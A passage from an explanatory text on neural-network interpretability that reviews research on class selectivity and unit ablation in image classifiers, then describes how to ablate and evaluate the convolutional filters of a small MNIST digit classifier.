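However, class selectivity is a poor measure of how nameable a first-layer filter is. A perfect edge detector may respond equally to all ten digits and so have a selectivity of 0. A unit with an average activation of 2 for 0, 6, 8 and 9 and 0 for the other digits is an excellent loop detector, but its selectivity is only 0.5, because m₁ is 2 and m₂ is 6/9. A vague unit that averages 3 for 7s and 1 for every other digit has the same selectivity. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) report in *Selectivity considered harmful* that Ukita (2018) did find that removing units with a strong preference for one orientation hurt convolutional networks more than removing units with a weak preference. This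 result is closer to what people claim about edge filters, and its direction is opposite to that of the class selectivity result.

The size of a filter's weights may be a better guide to the effect of removing it. Morcos and colleagues cite work on pruning (removing units to make networks smaller) in which the sum of a filter's absolute weights predicted this effect. In their own networks, this sum was either unrelated to class selectivity or negatively correlated with it.

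### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, object that overall accuracy hides what a unit does. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, one unit in the fifth layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

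Zhou and colleagues confirm that selective units matter less for overall accuracy. But removing a more selective unit did more damage to accuracy on the class most affected. The sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted both the overall damage and the damage to that class.

Looking for the worst-affected class can exaggerate the damage, because some class will always lose accuracy by chance. Suppose removing a unit randomly turns about 2 per cent of the answers in every class from right to wrong and another 2 per cent from wrong to right. With 200 test images per class, as in the place data, the worst of 365 classes will typically lose about 4 points. With 50 images per class, as in ImageNet, the worst of 1,000 will lose about 9. The losses for beds and waterfalls are far too large to be due to chance, but a 10-point loss on ImageNet might be.

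The objection is also weaker for a digit classifier. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 20 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points, but with ten classes it lowers it by 2 points. Serious damage to one digit on MNIST would therefore be easy to see in overall accuracy, yet Morcos and colleagues found almost no relationship between selectivity and the loss in overall accuracy.

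### Units that back each other up

A unit can also seem unimportant because another one does the same job. If two filters both detect horizontal bars, and either is enough to recognise a 7, removing one does no harm unless the other is removed too. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) therefore removed increasingly large groups of neurons from small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Removing a group often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each member alone. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the result as a mild benefit from selectivity that single ablations had not shown, but still suggests that the class selectivity of single neurons may be a misleading distraction.

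Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. Removing the five units that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups made almost no difference. They chose each unit by how much its removal reduced accuracy, so these results show how concentrated the information about a class is, not whether selective or nameable units carry it.

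If ablation greatly reduces a network's accuracy, the network may depend on an accident of its training images, so a large effect isn't a sign of quality. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on partly shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise images. As units were removed at random, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the unaltered CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

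### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can only show what happens when a trained network loses a unit that the rest of the network has learned to depend on. To find out whether networks need selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss (the quantity that training reduces) that rewards or penalises the average selectivity of the units. They trained 20 copies of the network at each setting of this term.

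| Network and dataset | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 down to 0.22 | up from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 down to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| Similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
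| Similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength the researchers tried. In ResNet-18, a strong reward reduced accuracy to about 25 per cent. They conclude that selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for good classification.

A network might satisfy the penalty by moving its class information from single units into combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective weighted sum of units. Its selectivity generally fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into combinations. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. The example network has only two convolutional layers, so this exception could apply to all of its filters.

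Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the role of class-selective units depends on their depth in the network and the stage of training. In ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers. Removing selective units from those layers always did less harm than removing random ones, though the difference was smaller at the start of training. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more harm than removing random ones. Penalising selectivity from the beginning lowered the final accuracy, but starting the penalty after five passes made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues therefore regard the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network as leftovers from an early stage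 of learning.

This partly conflicts with the earlier result that ResNet-18 improved when the penalty applied throughout training. The networks and datasets differ in size, and nobody has shown which difference explains the conflict. For a network with two convolutional layers, the findings about early layers and the findings about layers near the output could both apply.

Evidence from three 2026 papers is also mixed. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* found that switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in a general-purpose audio model affected its classification of musical genres, while switching off random neurons had no effect. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* found that restoring the 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy corruption of images, did not improve image reconstruction. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones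 in Image Classification Neural Networks?* notes that the earlier studies all removed whole units or groups of units, and instead examines individual weights ranked by size. None of this work justifies judging a unit's importance by how easy it is to name.

### Ablating the filters of a small classifier

In the example network, you can test every convolutional filter. Removing each of the 96 filters in turn and classifying the 10,000 test digits takes about 1.2 trillion multiplications, the same number as passing the training images through the network 16 times. Testing all 496 pairs of first-layer filters takes about five times as many, and helps to find filters that compensate for each other when one is removed.

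The prediction should go in the same dated file as the label before the unit is removed. If the label is "closed loop" and you think the network uses the unit to recognise loops, removing the unit should lower the scores for 0, 6, 8 and 9 on images of those digits. It should also affect a 2 written with a loop more than a 2 without one.

Accuracy is too coarse for many of these tests. A network that classifies 99 per cent of digits correctly usually scores the right digit well above the others, so an ablation can lower that score considerably without changing any answers. Recording the margin between the correct score and the highest other score for each image makes these effects visible. Any drop in the margin should also be compared with a baseline, for example the average drop from removing other filters whose activations are about as strong.

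Zero ablation is a reasonable start because the example network has a ReLU after each pooling step, so its later layers often receive zeros. For resampling, it's best to replace the whole activation map with one from another digit of the same class, then with one from a different class. If only the map from the different class hurts performance, the network relies on something in the map that distinguishes the classes. If both hurt performance, it also relies on the map matching the particular image, such as in the position or slant of a stroke.
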